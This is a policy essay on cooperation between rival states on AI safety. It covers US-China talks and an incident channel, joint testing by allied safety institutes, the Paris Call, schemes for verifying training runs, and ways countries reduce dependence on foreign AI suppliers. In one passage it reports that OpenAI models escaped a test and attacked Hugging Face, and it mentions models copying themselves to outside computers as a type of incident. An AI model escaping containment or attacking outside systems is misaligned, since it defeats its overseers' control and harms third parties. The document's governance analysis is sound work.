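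Cooperation on the station may have survived for reasons other than dependence. The station has almost no military value, so working together caused little political trouble at home for either government, and Russia had no other station to send its cosmonauts to. Engineers in Houston and Moscow had also worked together daily for more than 20 years. But Russia ended other peaceful projects that had lasted for years, including much of the nuclear security work, which benefited Russia directly. The simplest explanation for the difference is that suddenly ending cooperation on the station would have endangered both countries' crews and a station neither could run alone.

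NASA has been reducing its dependence on Russia. It has practised raising the station's orbit with American cargo ships, and in June 2024 it awarded SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million to build a vehicle to bring the station down after 2030. The partners had earlier planned to use Russian cargo ships for that. Russia's present commitment ends in 2028, so the Americans may have to keep the station in orbit for two years without a Russian promise to help.

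## What rival states have agreed to share on AI safety

So far, the American and Chinese governments have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and they expect to exchange methods for testing models. They have no joint AI project that would be as hard for either to leave as the International Space Station is for its partners. America's allies have gone further and run tests together, without China.

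### What Washington and Beijing have promised

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) states that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the White House's summary at the time did not include that broader commitment. If they agreed only to human control over the decision, AI could still detect a supposed attack and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

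Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The Americans wanted to discuss jointly monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

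| Date | What the leaders agreed | What is publicly known to have followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No joint way of checking |
| May 2026 | To start talks on AI safety | One session in September |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No announcement of who runs the channel |
| November 2026 | People will be involved in major military decisions that use AI | An American description, but no published text |

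Both governments announced the September agreement in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither government defined an "incident". By 17 November they had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

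Without a definition, it is unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing today about an incident like the one in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed that attack itself, so an alert would have added little. The channel would be most useful for an accident that a lab had concealed, but a government might want to conceal it too. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted the accident only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. An escaped AI model might leave no evidence that foreigners could trace to its source.

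A channel also fails if one side refuses to use it, as China has done during past disputes. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 China suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the latest American chip restrictions to strain relations. But the trade talks give the AI dialogue regular meetings and senior negotiators, which the Geneva talks never had.

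#### The Shenzhen agreement on military AI

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only detailed account of the November agreement on American television the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

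The broad version of the promise would cover a drone choosing its target, while the narrow version would allow the drone to choose if a person had started the operation. The broad version would conflict with the Pentagon's refusal in February to accept Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons. Trump is unlikely to have promised Xi a limit that his own military had just punished a company for requesting, so the narrow version is more plausible.

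The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. There is no public sign yet that they have done so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments also disagree about who else should be involved. In September a Chinese spokesman said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though he also welcomed talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).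 For now, direct talks are the only form of cooperation both accept.

### How allied institutes test models together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members ran three joint tests in the network's first year.

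| Exercise | Leaders | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, inventing facts that are not in a given text, and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards on crime, privacy and intellectual property, and resistance to jailbreaks, in ten languages |
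| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain | Open and closed models working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information and fraud, in nine languages, and hacking |

In the first exercise, the institutes found that small differences in method could change the result for what was supposed to be the same model. How a tester hosts the model can also affect the result, because cloud companies often compress large models to run them more cheaply. Two governments could therefore disagree about a model's safety without either being dishonest.

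The second exercise covered languages as different as Farsi, Kiswahili, Telugu and Mandarin, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The testers used an AI model to grade the answers and had people check its grades. The people disagreed with some of them, and the model's reliability varied by language. Human graders also needed clearer instructions. If a model warns the user and then gives half of a dangerous recipe, one grader may call that a refusal and another a failure. The participants recommended adapting prompts to local culture instead of translating them word for word.

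The third exercise was mainly about how to test agents, so the participants paid more attention to methodological problems than to which model did best. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, although it had helped lead the first.

These tests required little trust. The first two used models that anyone could download, so no government had to reveal a secret model or ask a developer for special access. The exercises improved the institutes' methods but did not give any member early access to another country's best models. AISI still had to negotiate such access with two American companies and the White House in 2026.

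China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025, several Chinese universities and research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they present abroad as China's counterpart to these institutes. China's internet regulator also examines public chatbots before release, mainly for illegal or politically unwelcome content. Chinese experts contributed to the interim international scientific report on AI safety, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as the work of 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

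The network's members can do a lot without China. Singapore can arrange tests in Mandarin, and AISI and CAISI have tested Chinese models themselves. But members cannot see what happens inside Chinese labs before a model is released, and China would not have to show them even if it joined the network.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to bring a wider group together on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains promises about testing, responsibility and incident reporting.

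The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to the list and omits one of the original companies, Japan's Sakana AI, without explanation. Singapore, which led or helped to lead all three joint tests, is on neither list.

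The United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The declaration therefore lacks the signatures of the two governments with the most influence over frontier models and two of the largest American developers.

Its most useful promise may be to publish test results, except for sensitive findings, in a common format and to create a shared public collection of testing methods. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They accepted outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and where consistent with existing arrangements. That wording would not have helped AISI in September, when the existing arrangement let Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their models.

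The signers were even more cautious about incidents. They promised to share alerts, but agreed only to explore whether a new international mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. There are no shared limits on risk, so a company could keep most of these promises while releasing a model that another signer considered dangerous.

### Which research rivals can share

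Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research the United States and China could work on together without giving too much away. They consider four dangers:

- The research could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
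- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these tests to four areas and judge agreed procedures and research on ways to verify claims about AI to be easier than shared infrastructure and joint evaluation of models. They don't recommend avoiding the two harder areas.

Bucknall and colleagues count verification among the easier areas for cooperation, although American and Russian scientists failed for decades to agree on a device for checking warheads. Their paper is about developing verification methods, which two teams can do with harmless equipment. Using them in a rival's working data centre is a later and much harder step. Bucknall and colleagues accept that inspectors there could learn about the hardware and its vulnerabilities, and that a partner could build in a weakness that would later let it fake compliance.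 They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. This would help, but the XZ Utils backdoor got into an official release even though anyone could read most of the code.

The ranking also leaves out large differences within each area. Testing whether a model gives biased answers reveals almost nothing about national security, while testing whether it can attack a power grid may reveal a lot. The subject of a test probably matters more than which of the four areas it falls under. The paper also lists no author from a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rank the dangers differently. After the H20 dispute, they would probably worry more about hidden functions in American equipment than about leaking knowledge.

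#### An easy case: shared testing standards

A testing standard might specify how many attempts a model gets, how long it may work, whether its safeguards are on, and what counts as success. These choices can change the result. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a simulated attack on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that it failed. A tester who allows ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of seeing at least one success. American and Chinese testers could agree to use the same number of attempts without showing each other a model or a chip.

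Standards do well on the paper's four tests because they mostly record what both sides already know. The remaining danger is political, as Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standards to favour their own products. CAISI's formal mandate includes American "dominance" of international standards. A standard based on outcomes, such as whether a model helped an untrained person make a weapon, would be harder to skew in this way than one that required a particular company's software.

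Even here, the techniques testers use to bring out the best a model can do are hard to share, because they can also improve a product. A test of dangerous abilities is useful only if the testers use such techniques. The researchers cite the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tests and which some developers later built into their models. The two governments could agree that each tester must make a serious effort but may keep their best techniques secret, though each government would then have to trust that the other had really tried.

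Agreeing on a common definition of an incident would be an even easier first step, and the new alert channel already needs one. The definition could list a few clear cases, such as a model that copies itself to outside computers or attacks a real organisation during a test.

#### A hard case: shared testing computers

Sharing software is manageable for rivals, but sharing computers is more difficult. The network's first joint test used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI), and Bucknall and colleagues think such tools probably reveal nothing sensitive.

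The paper discusses an international research cluster, comparable to the CERN physics laboratory or the space station. Researchers from both countries could use it for safety experiments too large for a university. But the cluster's chips could also train a hacking model, so someone would have to monitor what each team ran. A monitor from one country would see the other's tests and could learn what worried the other country. The country that hosted the cluster could also shut the other out.

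The choice of chips would give one government more control. If the cluster used Nvidia chips, Beijing would suspect a hidden kill switch. Under the November 2026 rule, the operator might also need an American licence before giving Chinese companies a large share of the computing power. If the cluster used Huawei chips, Washington would have the same suspicion, and American companies would be unlikely to load their best models onto them.

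Bucknall and colleagues argue that a shared system would make it easier to notice a rival's progress. This is true only of work done on that system, and the United States and China both have plenty of computers at home for anything they want to hide. The comparison with the space station is also weaker than it looks. Each country can test models alone, so a shared cluster would have little to protect it in a political crisis.

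A more modest arrangement would avoid most of these problems. Each country's testers could download the same open-weight model, run an agreed test on their own computers and compare results. They would learn where their methods differ without having to show each other a secret model. They could begin with a model that both have already tested. The exercise could prepare them for a crisis in which one government must decide whether to believe the other's test result, though it would not reveal what either side's unreleased models can do.

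### Who would control the instruments

A serious agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to verify compliance as well as comparable tests. If both countries promised not to train a model above a certain size without outside checks, for example, each would need evidence that the other was not secretly breaking the promise.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). As a model trains, the chips regularly record a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's current parameters. The owner keeps the training data and the full saved versions of the model, and declares how it trained the model. An inspector chooses some short stretches of training at random and has them repeated on computers that both sides trust. The hashes show whether the owner has since replaced a saved version, and the repeated training shows whether the declared method leads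 from one version to the next. Because chips round numbers slightly differently, the two results only have to match closely.

The inspector can repeat a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If the owner had to falsify 5% of the record to hide a forbidden experiment, 60 random checks would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing every false part. This assumes that the checks catch every false part they examine and that the inspector knows about every data centre, since checking one would not reveal another elsewhere.

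Shavit's method relies on the chip's firmware to record the hashes, which would give the chip's designer a central role. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe several largely separate layers of checking, so that an agreement would not depend on any one of them. The layers include features inside chips, monitoring devices attached from outside, and people such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

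| Part of the system | Who would control it | Who would probably object today |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and trade records | Each government, separately | Nobody could easily prevent it |
| Keys and firmware inside the chips | Nvidia, Huawei or another designer | China for Nvidia's chips, the United States for Huawei's |
| Recorders attached to network cables | Both sides, after building them together | Both, until each could check for tampering |
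| Computers that repeat the training | The host would keep them in its building; the inspector would help choose the parts | Both, because they would hold a secret model |
| Inspectors' visits | The host would open the doors; the inspector would choose when | Both, especially at military sites |

Recorders on cables look more promising than controls inside chips because both sides could examine them before installation and the owner could keep using its own chips. They would still raise the measuring-device problem that American and Russian weapons scientists never fully solved. A data centre makes that problem worse in one respect, because the recorder would have to stay in the rival's building for years, while an inspector might need only an hour with a warhead.

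Washington and Beijing would probably accept only the first row of the table today, but the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 suggests how they could begin on the others. American and Soviet scientists took their own instruments to each other's test sites and measured one nuclear explosion in each country. This helped the two governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out a cable recorder on a small cluster training an unimportant model, so that neither country would lose a secret if someone found a way to cheat.

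### The case against sharing

Sceptics object first that testing a model is closely related to improving it. A rival's engineers can use a good test of hacking ability as a score to raise, and the techniques that raise it may also make a better weapon. Rivals can avoid this by sharing only tests of harmless subjects, but then they leave out the dangers that most need joint attention. The objection is strong against joint tests of hacking or biological weapons, much weaker against an agreed reporting format, and weaker still against methods that AISI already shares freely.

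They also argue that talks help the side that is behind. AsiaOne reports that Bessent himself believes Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If Washington softened its export controls to keep the talks going, China would gain time to catch up and could lose interest in the talks once it caught up.

Fear of a quarrel with China may have delayed American action over Megaspeed, but it did not prevent the November rule on rented chips. Neither country has yet agreed to slow its AI development, so China has not gained time from the AI talks themselves. The concern that China could use talks to gain time would be more serious if the two countries negotiated a pause, because a laboratory that secretly continued could gain a decisive lead.

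According to Chow, former American officials think safety talks can show Washington how far Beijing has advanced and where it is vulnerable. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to say as little as possible. American officials have the same reason to be careful, so each side may learn little about the other's best models.

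The most difficult objection is that nobody can check the promises. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A promise to keep people in charge of military AI may be even harder to check. An officer who approves a computer's recommendations every few seconds is technically involved, and satellite images can't show whether the officer ever refuses one.

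Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states can agree to arms control only when inspectors can detect cheating without learning enough to give their own government a military advantage, which is often impossible. AI data centres may fail this condition even with better instruments, because an inspector who could see exactly what a cluster was doing might also learn how to attack it or copy its methods.

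Some promises are useful without inspection because breaking them would also hurt the side that broke them. Neither president wants a faulty computer to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep the 2024 promise whatever the other does. The same is partly true of incident alerts. If a Chinese model began attacking computers in both countries, Beijing would have a reason to alert Washington because it would want American help to stop the attacks. Beijing would have much less reason to report an accident that embarrassed a Chinese company and had not yet affected anyone else.

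Limits on profitable or militarily useful AI are different because each side could gain by cheating while the other complied. The sceptics are right that a promise to keep such limits gives very little assurance without checks. Even an alert channel could do harm if officials took silence as proof that nothing had gone wrong, so each country still needs to test the other's models and watch for attacks itself.

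## Ways to reduce the leverage and what they cost

Even a country that does its own testing needs chips, computing power and often the developer's permission, and a foreign supplier can withhold all three. Governments can reduce this risk in several ways. Some of these measures protect against a cut-off but not against a supplier that watches its customers or secretly alters a model.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost | What still depends on others |
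|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier | A cut-off by one company; comparing the two may reveal alteration | Maintaining two systems | Both suppliers may answer to the same government |
| Stockpiled chips | A ban on new deliveries | Chips lose value quickly | Software updates and all closed models |
| Foreign models run at home | A cut-off and observation, if local staff run a disconnected copy | Guarding a very valuable file | New versions, and training nobody local has seen |
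| Weights held in escrow | A cut-off, for models already deposited | Guarding the file, and disputes over its release | New versions |
| A national model | All three kinds of leverage, for that model | Very high and rising | Chips, and access to everyone else's models |
| Pooling among middle powers | A cut-off, in part | Sharing control and scarce capacity | Anything no member makes |

### Second suppliers and stockpiles

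Adding a second supplier is often the cheapest protection, but it helps only customers who can switch. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, reports that Amazon and Microsoft take 70% to 80% of the revenue in Britain's cloud market. Fewer than 1% of customers switch each year, and 59% of organisations call the difficulty and expense of switching their top concern about the market.

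The institute advises Britain against building a national cloud to compete. UKCloud, a British-owned provider, collapsed, and the combined market share of European and other allied providers has fallen from about 26% in 2017 to 10%. Larry Ellison, a founder of the American cloud company Oracle, is a major donor to the institute, but the fall in market share supports its advice.

A second American supplier also gives little protection against an order from Washington. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cloud company has a 5% chance of cutting off a British customer in a given year for its own reasons, and that the American government has a 2% chance of ordering all of them to do so. A customer with one supplier has about a 7% chance of losing its service. With two suppliers, the chance of losing both falls to about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the risk of a government order. Adding a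 third American company would barely reduce that chance, but adding a French one could reduce it further.

Chips that a country already owns, such as the 5,448 Nvidia chips in Britain's £225 million Isambard-AI supercomputer, will keep working after an export ban. But if the computing power that a given sum buys grows by 30% a year, a new machine will do about 2.9 times (1.3⁴) as much work as a four-year-old one that cost the same. Governments therefore do better to use their spare chips, and decide in advance who will give up computing time in an emergency, than to store them. Having chips would still not give testers access to closed models.

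### Running foreign models at home

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think Britain should protect itself from a "foreign kill switch" by running frontier models locally instead of trying to build its own (University of Surrey, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK*, 2026). They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other, because commercial contracts did not protect anyone in June.

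The protection depends on who runs the computers. An American company that runs its model in a London data centre can still read the prompts, change the model and close the account. If British staff run a copy on disconnected machines, the company can do none of these things. The Pentagon used Claude in much this way, so this is technically feasible.

But the Pentagon is an American customer. To offer Britain the same arrangement, a developer would have to send the model file, its most valuable secret, abroad, which would give thieves another place to steal it from. The US government could also forbid the delivery, because sending a model file to another country fits the usual meaning of an export much better than answering a foreigner's questions online does.

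A guarantee between governments might remove the legal obstacle, and it has a partial precedent. In 2024 the State Department exempted much of America's defence trade with Britain and Australia from individual licences, after deciding that both had comparable export controls. A similar exemption for AI models would probably require Britain to restrict who else could use them. A future president could still withdraw it, though perhaps not immediately.

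AISI would gain a lot from a local copy, because it could run tests without showing the developer its prompts. It would still have to ask for each new model before release.

Escrow is a more limited version of the same idea. An independent agent holds an encrypted copy of the weights and releases it only under agreed conditions. Companies already use escrow for ordinary software, so that customers can maintain a program if its maker goes bankrupt. AI developers could go bankrupt too, because some frontier labs, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, rely on enormous investment.

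The parties could split the decryption key among the developer, the agent and the customer's government, so that any two of them could open the file. The agent and the government could then act without the developer, but neither could take the model alone. The parties would have to agree beforehand whether an American export ban is a reason to release the model. Even if they agreed that it is, an agent with business in the United States would be unlikely to defy the ban.

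No frontier developer seems to have made such an arrangement with a foreign government. The copy would also become less useful to customers with every new release, but after an accident, investigators could still use it to examine the exact version responsible, knowing that the developer had not changed it since.

### National models and pooling

A national model would free a country from foreign control of that model only, and building one keeps getting more expensive. Sim and colleagues count 40 leading models from the United States by 2025, 15 from China and three from Europe. They also report that the compute needed for training doubles roughly every five months. At that rate it grows about 150-fold in three years, far faster than chips get cheaper.

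Adapting someone else's open-weight model costs much less. Singapore's SEA-LION adapts Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to the languages of South-East Asia. Like other users of open models, Singapore still relies on the original developers for better ones. Woodward and Rogoyski also see a political risk in using open models as a backup. The American government has reportedly considered restricting Chinese models at home. If it persuaded its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of models and their backup.

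Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* proposes that like-minded states work together, as oil importers did when they set up the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil crisis. Members of the agency have to hold emergency oil stocks and act together when supplies fail. This could work for computing power because, as with oil, one member's supply can replace another's. Spare chips in Canada can run a British test, for example. It would not work for closed models such as Mythos, because no member would have a copy to lend.

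Middle powers could bargain as a group and refuse any early access that a developer did not offer to all of them. But each member would be tempted to accept a private offer, especially Britain, whose institute already gets more access than most. Joint purchasing has limits too. Britain accounts for only about 3% of world demand for cloud services, so Sim and colleagues suggest setting common standards with the European Union. They expect modest results while there are so few providers.

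### What "sovereign" AI products add

Companies now sell governments ready-made protection from foreign control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) compared the main products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They relied mostly on company announcements and generally counted only projects that the sellers presented as sovereign or gave a specific label, such as Nvidia's "AI factories".

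The study found predesigned AI data centres, or "factories", in 25 countries, and 18 projects under the OpenAI for Countries programme. It also reviewed some smaller companies, chosen less systematically. It did not test whether any product would keep working after a cut-off, so it is better evidence of what companies promise than of what would happen in a crisis.

For cloud services, the type of control depends largely on who runs the system:

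- **The American company runs it, with extra controls.** Microsoft's customers can keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, which makes their stored data unreadable to Microsoft. This limits observation, but Microsoft can still stop the service.
- **A local company runs it on American technology.** In France, S3NS uses Google's cloud software and belongs mostly to the defence company Thales, while Bleu uses Microsoft's. The aim is to put the data under French control, beyond the reach of American warrants. Amazon's European version has only staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it, so the legal protection is narrower.
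- **Local staff run it disconnected from the supplier.** Armies and intelligence agencies use systems like this, which should keep working if the supplier has to suspend its service. The researchers mention doubts about how isolated some of them really are.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often shift dependence instead of removing it. A government that leaves Amazon for a local cloud may come to depend more on Nvidia, and moving to another chipmaker would mean rewriting a lot of code. The most credible competitors to each American company are also American. Smaller sellers have the same problem, as even Sovereign Australia AI relies on Nvidia's chips. A seller can also change its plans without the government's agreement, as OpenAI did when it shelved Stargate UK, its British data centre project.

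OpenAI argues, reasonably, that most countries cannot realistically own a frontier model and should aim instead for good access adapted to local needs. Nvidia offers ownership, since a country can buy its chips and run its open-weight models on them. Some local developers are getting access to advanced chips for the first time.

Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. The Stanford researchers interpret this as an admission that the companies remain exposed to American orders. The promise has some value because a judge might block an order, but Anthropic had only hours to comply with an order in June.

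In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), James Landay tells governments to aim for "calibrating interdependence" instead of eliminating dependence. This advice suits Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon better than the findings do, which are not flattering to them. All four companies have given money to Stanford HAI, and Landay, one of the researchers, is a consultant to Google.

### Britain's plans after the June order

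The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption from the American order against Fable and Mythos and did not get one. On 7 July, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) cited the order as evidence that even an ally's decision could deprive Britain of important technology.

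Ministers had treated sovereignty as leverage, meaning Britain could be secure without owning every part of a technology. The committee thought the order exposed the weakness of this approach, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that the committee wanted ministers to decide what the country must own, what it can develop with partners and what it can safely get from others.

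The government had refused to publish such a list on national security grounds. The committee replied that Russia and China probably learned nothing new from these plans, while secrecy was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty*.

Ministers' evidence the next day showed why companies might be confused. The technology secretary said she would like sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and compute, according to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told another committee that Britain was not trying to spend large sums on a frontier language model. They may not have disagreed, because Narayan did want leading British models for subjects such as drug discovery, but a company deciding what to build would still have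 needed clarification.

Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. By that estimate, foreign companies or governments could restrict most of the capacity in Britain.

#### Estimating the cost of losing access

In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to frontier models would harm Britain, according to *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a blog post by Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software. Officials were to estimate what British companies would lose by waiting even a few weeks for a model that foreign competitors already had. They were also to consider whether foreign users could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone fixed them.

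They expected to finish within weeks, but the government does not seem to have published a result. The reported questions also do not cover what AISI would lose as a tester.

A good estimate of the expected loss from a cut-off would help the government decide how much protection to buy. Suppose a cut-off cost Britain £200 million a week, an invented figure, and there was a 10% chance each year of one lasting six weeks. The expected loss would be 0.1 × 6 × £200 million = £120 million a year. A backup that halved the interruption would then be worth up to £60 million a year.

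#### What the government has funded

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits up to £2 billion to public computing by 2030. eWeek lists a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million programme, Sovereign AI, that gives British founders money and supercomputer time. A £100 million competition for British AI start-ups followed in August (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026). On 2 December Narayan announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Some of these sums may overlap.

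These programmes are small next to what the frontier labs spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in an average month than Britain has promised for public computing by 2030. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, reports that critics in Britain want urgent investment in domestic firms. But none of these programmes would give AISI access to an unreleased American model.

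Better planning would cost much less. According to the news site DIGIT, MPs have complained that Britain's National Risk Register treats dependence on a few foreign technology companies as a "chronic" risk, a category that does not require emergency planning. Woodward and Rogoyski want such registers and the terms of government purchases to cover the loss of frontier AI. They also argue that a pound spent on basic network security protects Britain more today than a pound spent on training an advanced model.

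### Becoming indispensable to the supplier

A country can also try to make suppliers depend on it in return. Narayan described this to MPs as a "ladder of strategic leverage" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, transcript, 2026). Britain would first secure enough foreign chips, then buy from more suppliers, and finally build selected technologies of its own, including tools for AI trust and safety and chips for running finished models.

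Narayan had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips and approached Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova as alternatives to Nvidia. All three companies are American, though Narayan said British chipmakers were involved too.

Onwurah had explained the logic in March, without endorsing it, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). If Britain led the world in protein folding, for example, an American company might hesitate to switch off its AI when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland. Leverage could also help in an ordinary shortage. *Europe 2031*, a report described in the New Statesman (2026), expects demand for AI to outgrow the world's computing power, and Europe to lose access to the best models unless it owns something the suppliers need.

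Sim and colleagues call this strategy "leverage as deterrence" and use ASML as a case study. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that can print the most advanced chips. It sells about 40 of its most advanced machines a year, at prices starting at roughly $220 million each, and a competitor would need years to catch up.

Even so, the Netherlands can hardly use this position. It relies on American military protection, and American policy has influenced which machines it lets ASML sell to China. ASML has so few large customers that losing a main market could ruin it, and any threat gives customers another reason to develop a substitute. Sim and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such leverage in reserve and using it with allies.

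AISI's testing skill gives Britain a much weaker bargaining position than ASML gives the Netherlands. American developers benefit from AISI's work, and some American experts rate AISI above CAISI, but Britain still got no exemption in June and no early access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Developers can turn to CAISI, METR or SecureBio instead, and they can use AISI's Inspect software for free. Carrying out a threat to stop testing would also mostly harm the public, including the British public.

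AISI's staff also need access to frontier models to stay good at testing them, so a long exclusion would gradually weaken the expertise Britain has to offer. A law requiring AISI to test models before developers sell them in Britain would give its work more weight, but a developer might respond by launching there later.

Skill in testing AI systems is more useful as protection than as leverage. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the British industry group techUK, argues that a customer who cannot identify a system's failures has to rely on the vendor. AISI can at least check suppliers' claims about the models the British government buys.

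Britain's closest equivalent to ASML is probably Arm, the Cambridge company whose processor designs Nvidia uses alongside its AI chips. But Japan's SoftBank owns most of Arm, so British ministers would have trouble using it as leverage in a dispute. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends building national strengths and alliances together, which seems more realistic than looking for one decisive technology.

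### Whether self-sufficiency would make AI safer

If every large country could supply its own chips and models, each would be protected from coercion but would have less reason for restraint, because it would lose little by breaking with the others. Russia kept the space station running in 2022 partly because it needed American electricity, and a second, fully Russian station would have removed that reason. Fear of losing rare earths gave the American government a similar reason to be careful with China.

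It would also create more frontier developers to watch. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 8% with four developers (1 − 0.98⁴) and about 22% with 12. The real figures are unknown, but new developers would probably have less experience and might skip tests to catch up. AISI already has trouble getting early access from two American companies, and a state-backed developer in a country that distrusts Britain would be harder to persuade.

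Supporters of greater independence can reply that Britain would lose far more than the United States if American companies stopped serving it, so a British backup would leave Washington almost as restrained as before. The backup might even make the relationship steadier, because British testers would have less reason to soften their findings.

Most of the remedies, such as a second cloud supplier, a local copy of Claude or a shared reserve of chips, also would not create a new frontier developer. Modest national models like Switzerland's Apertus add little danger because they are well behind the frontier.

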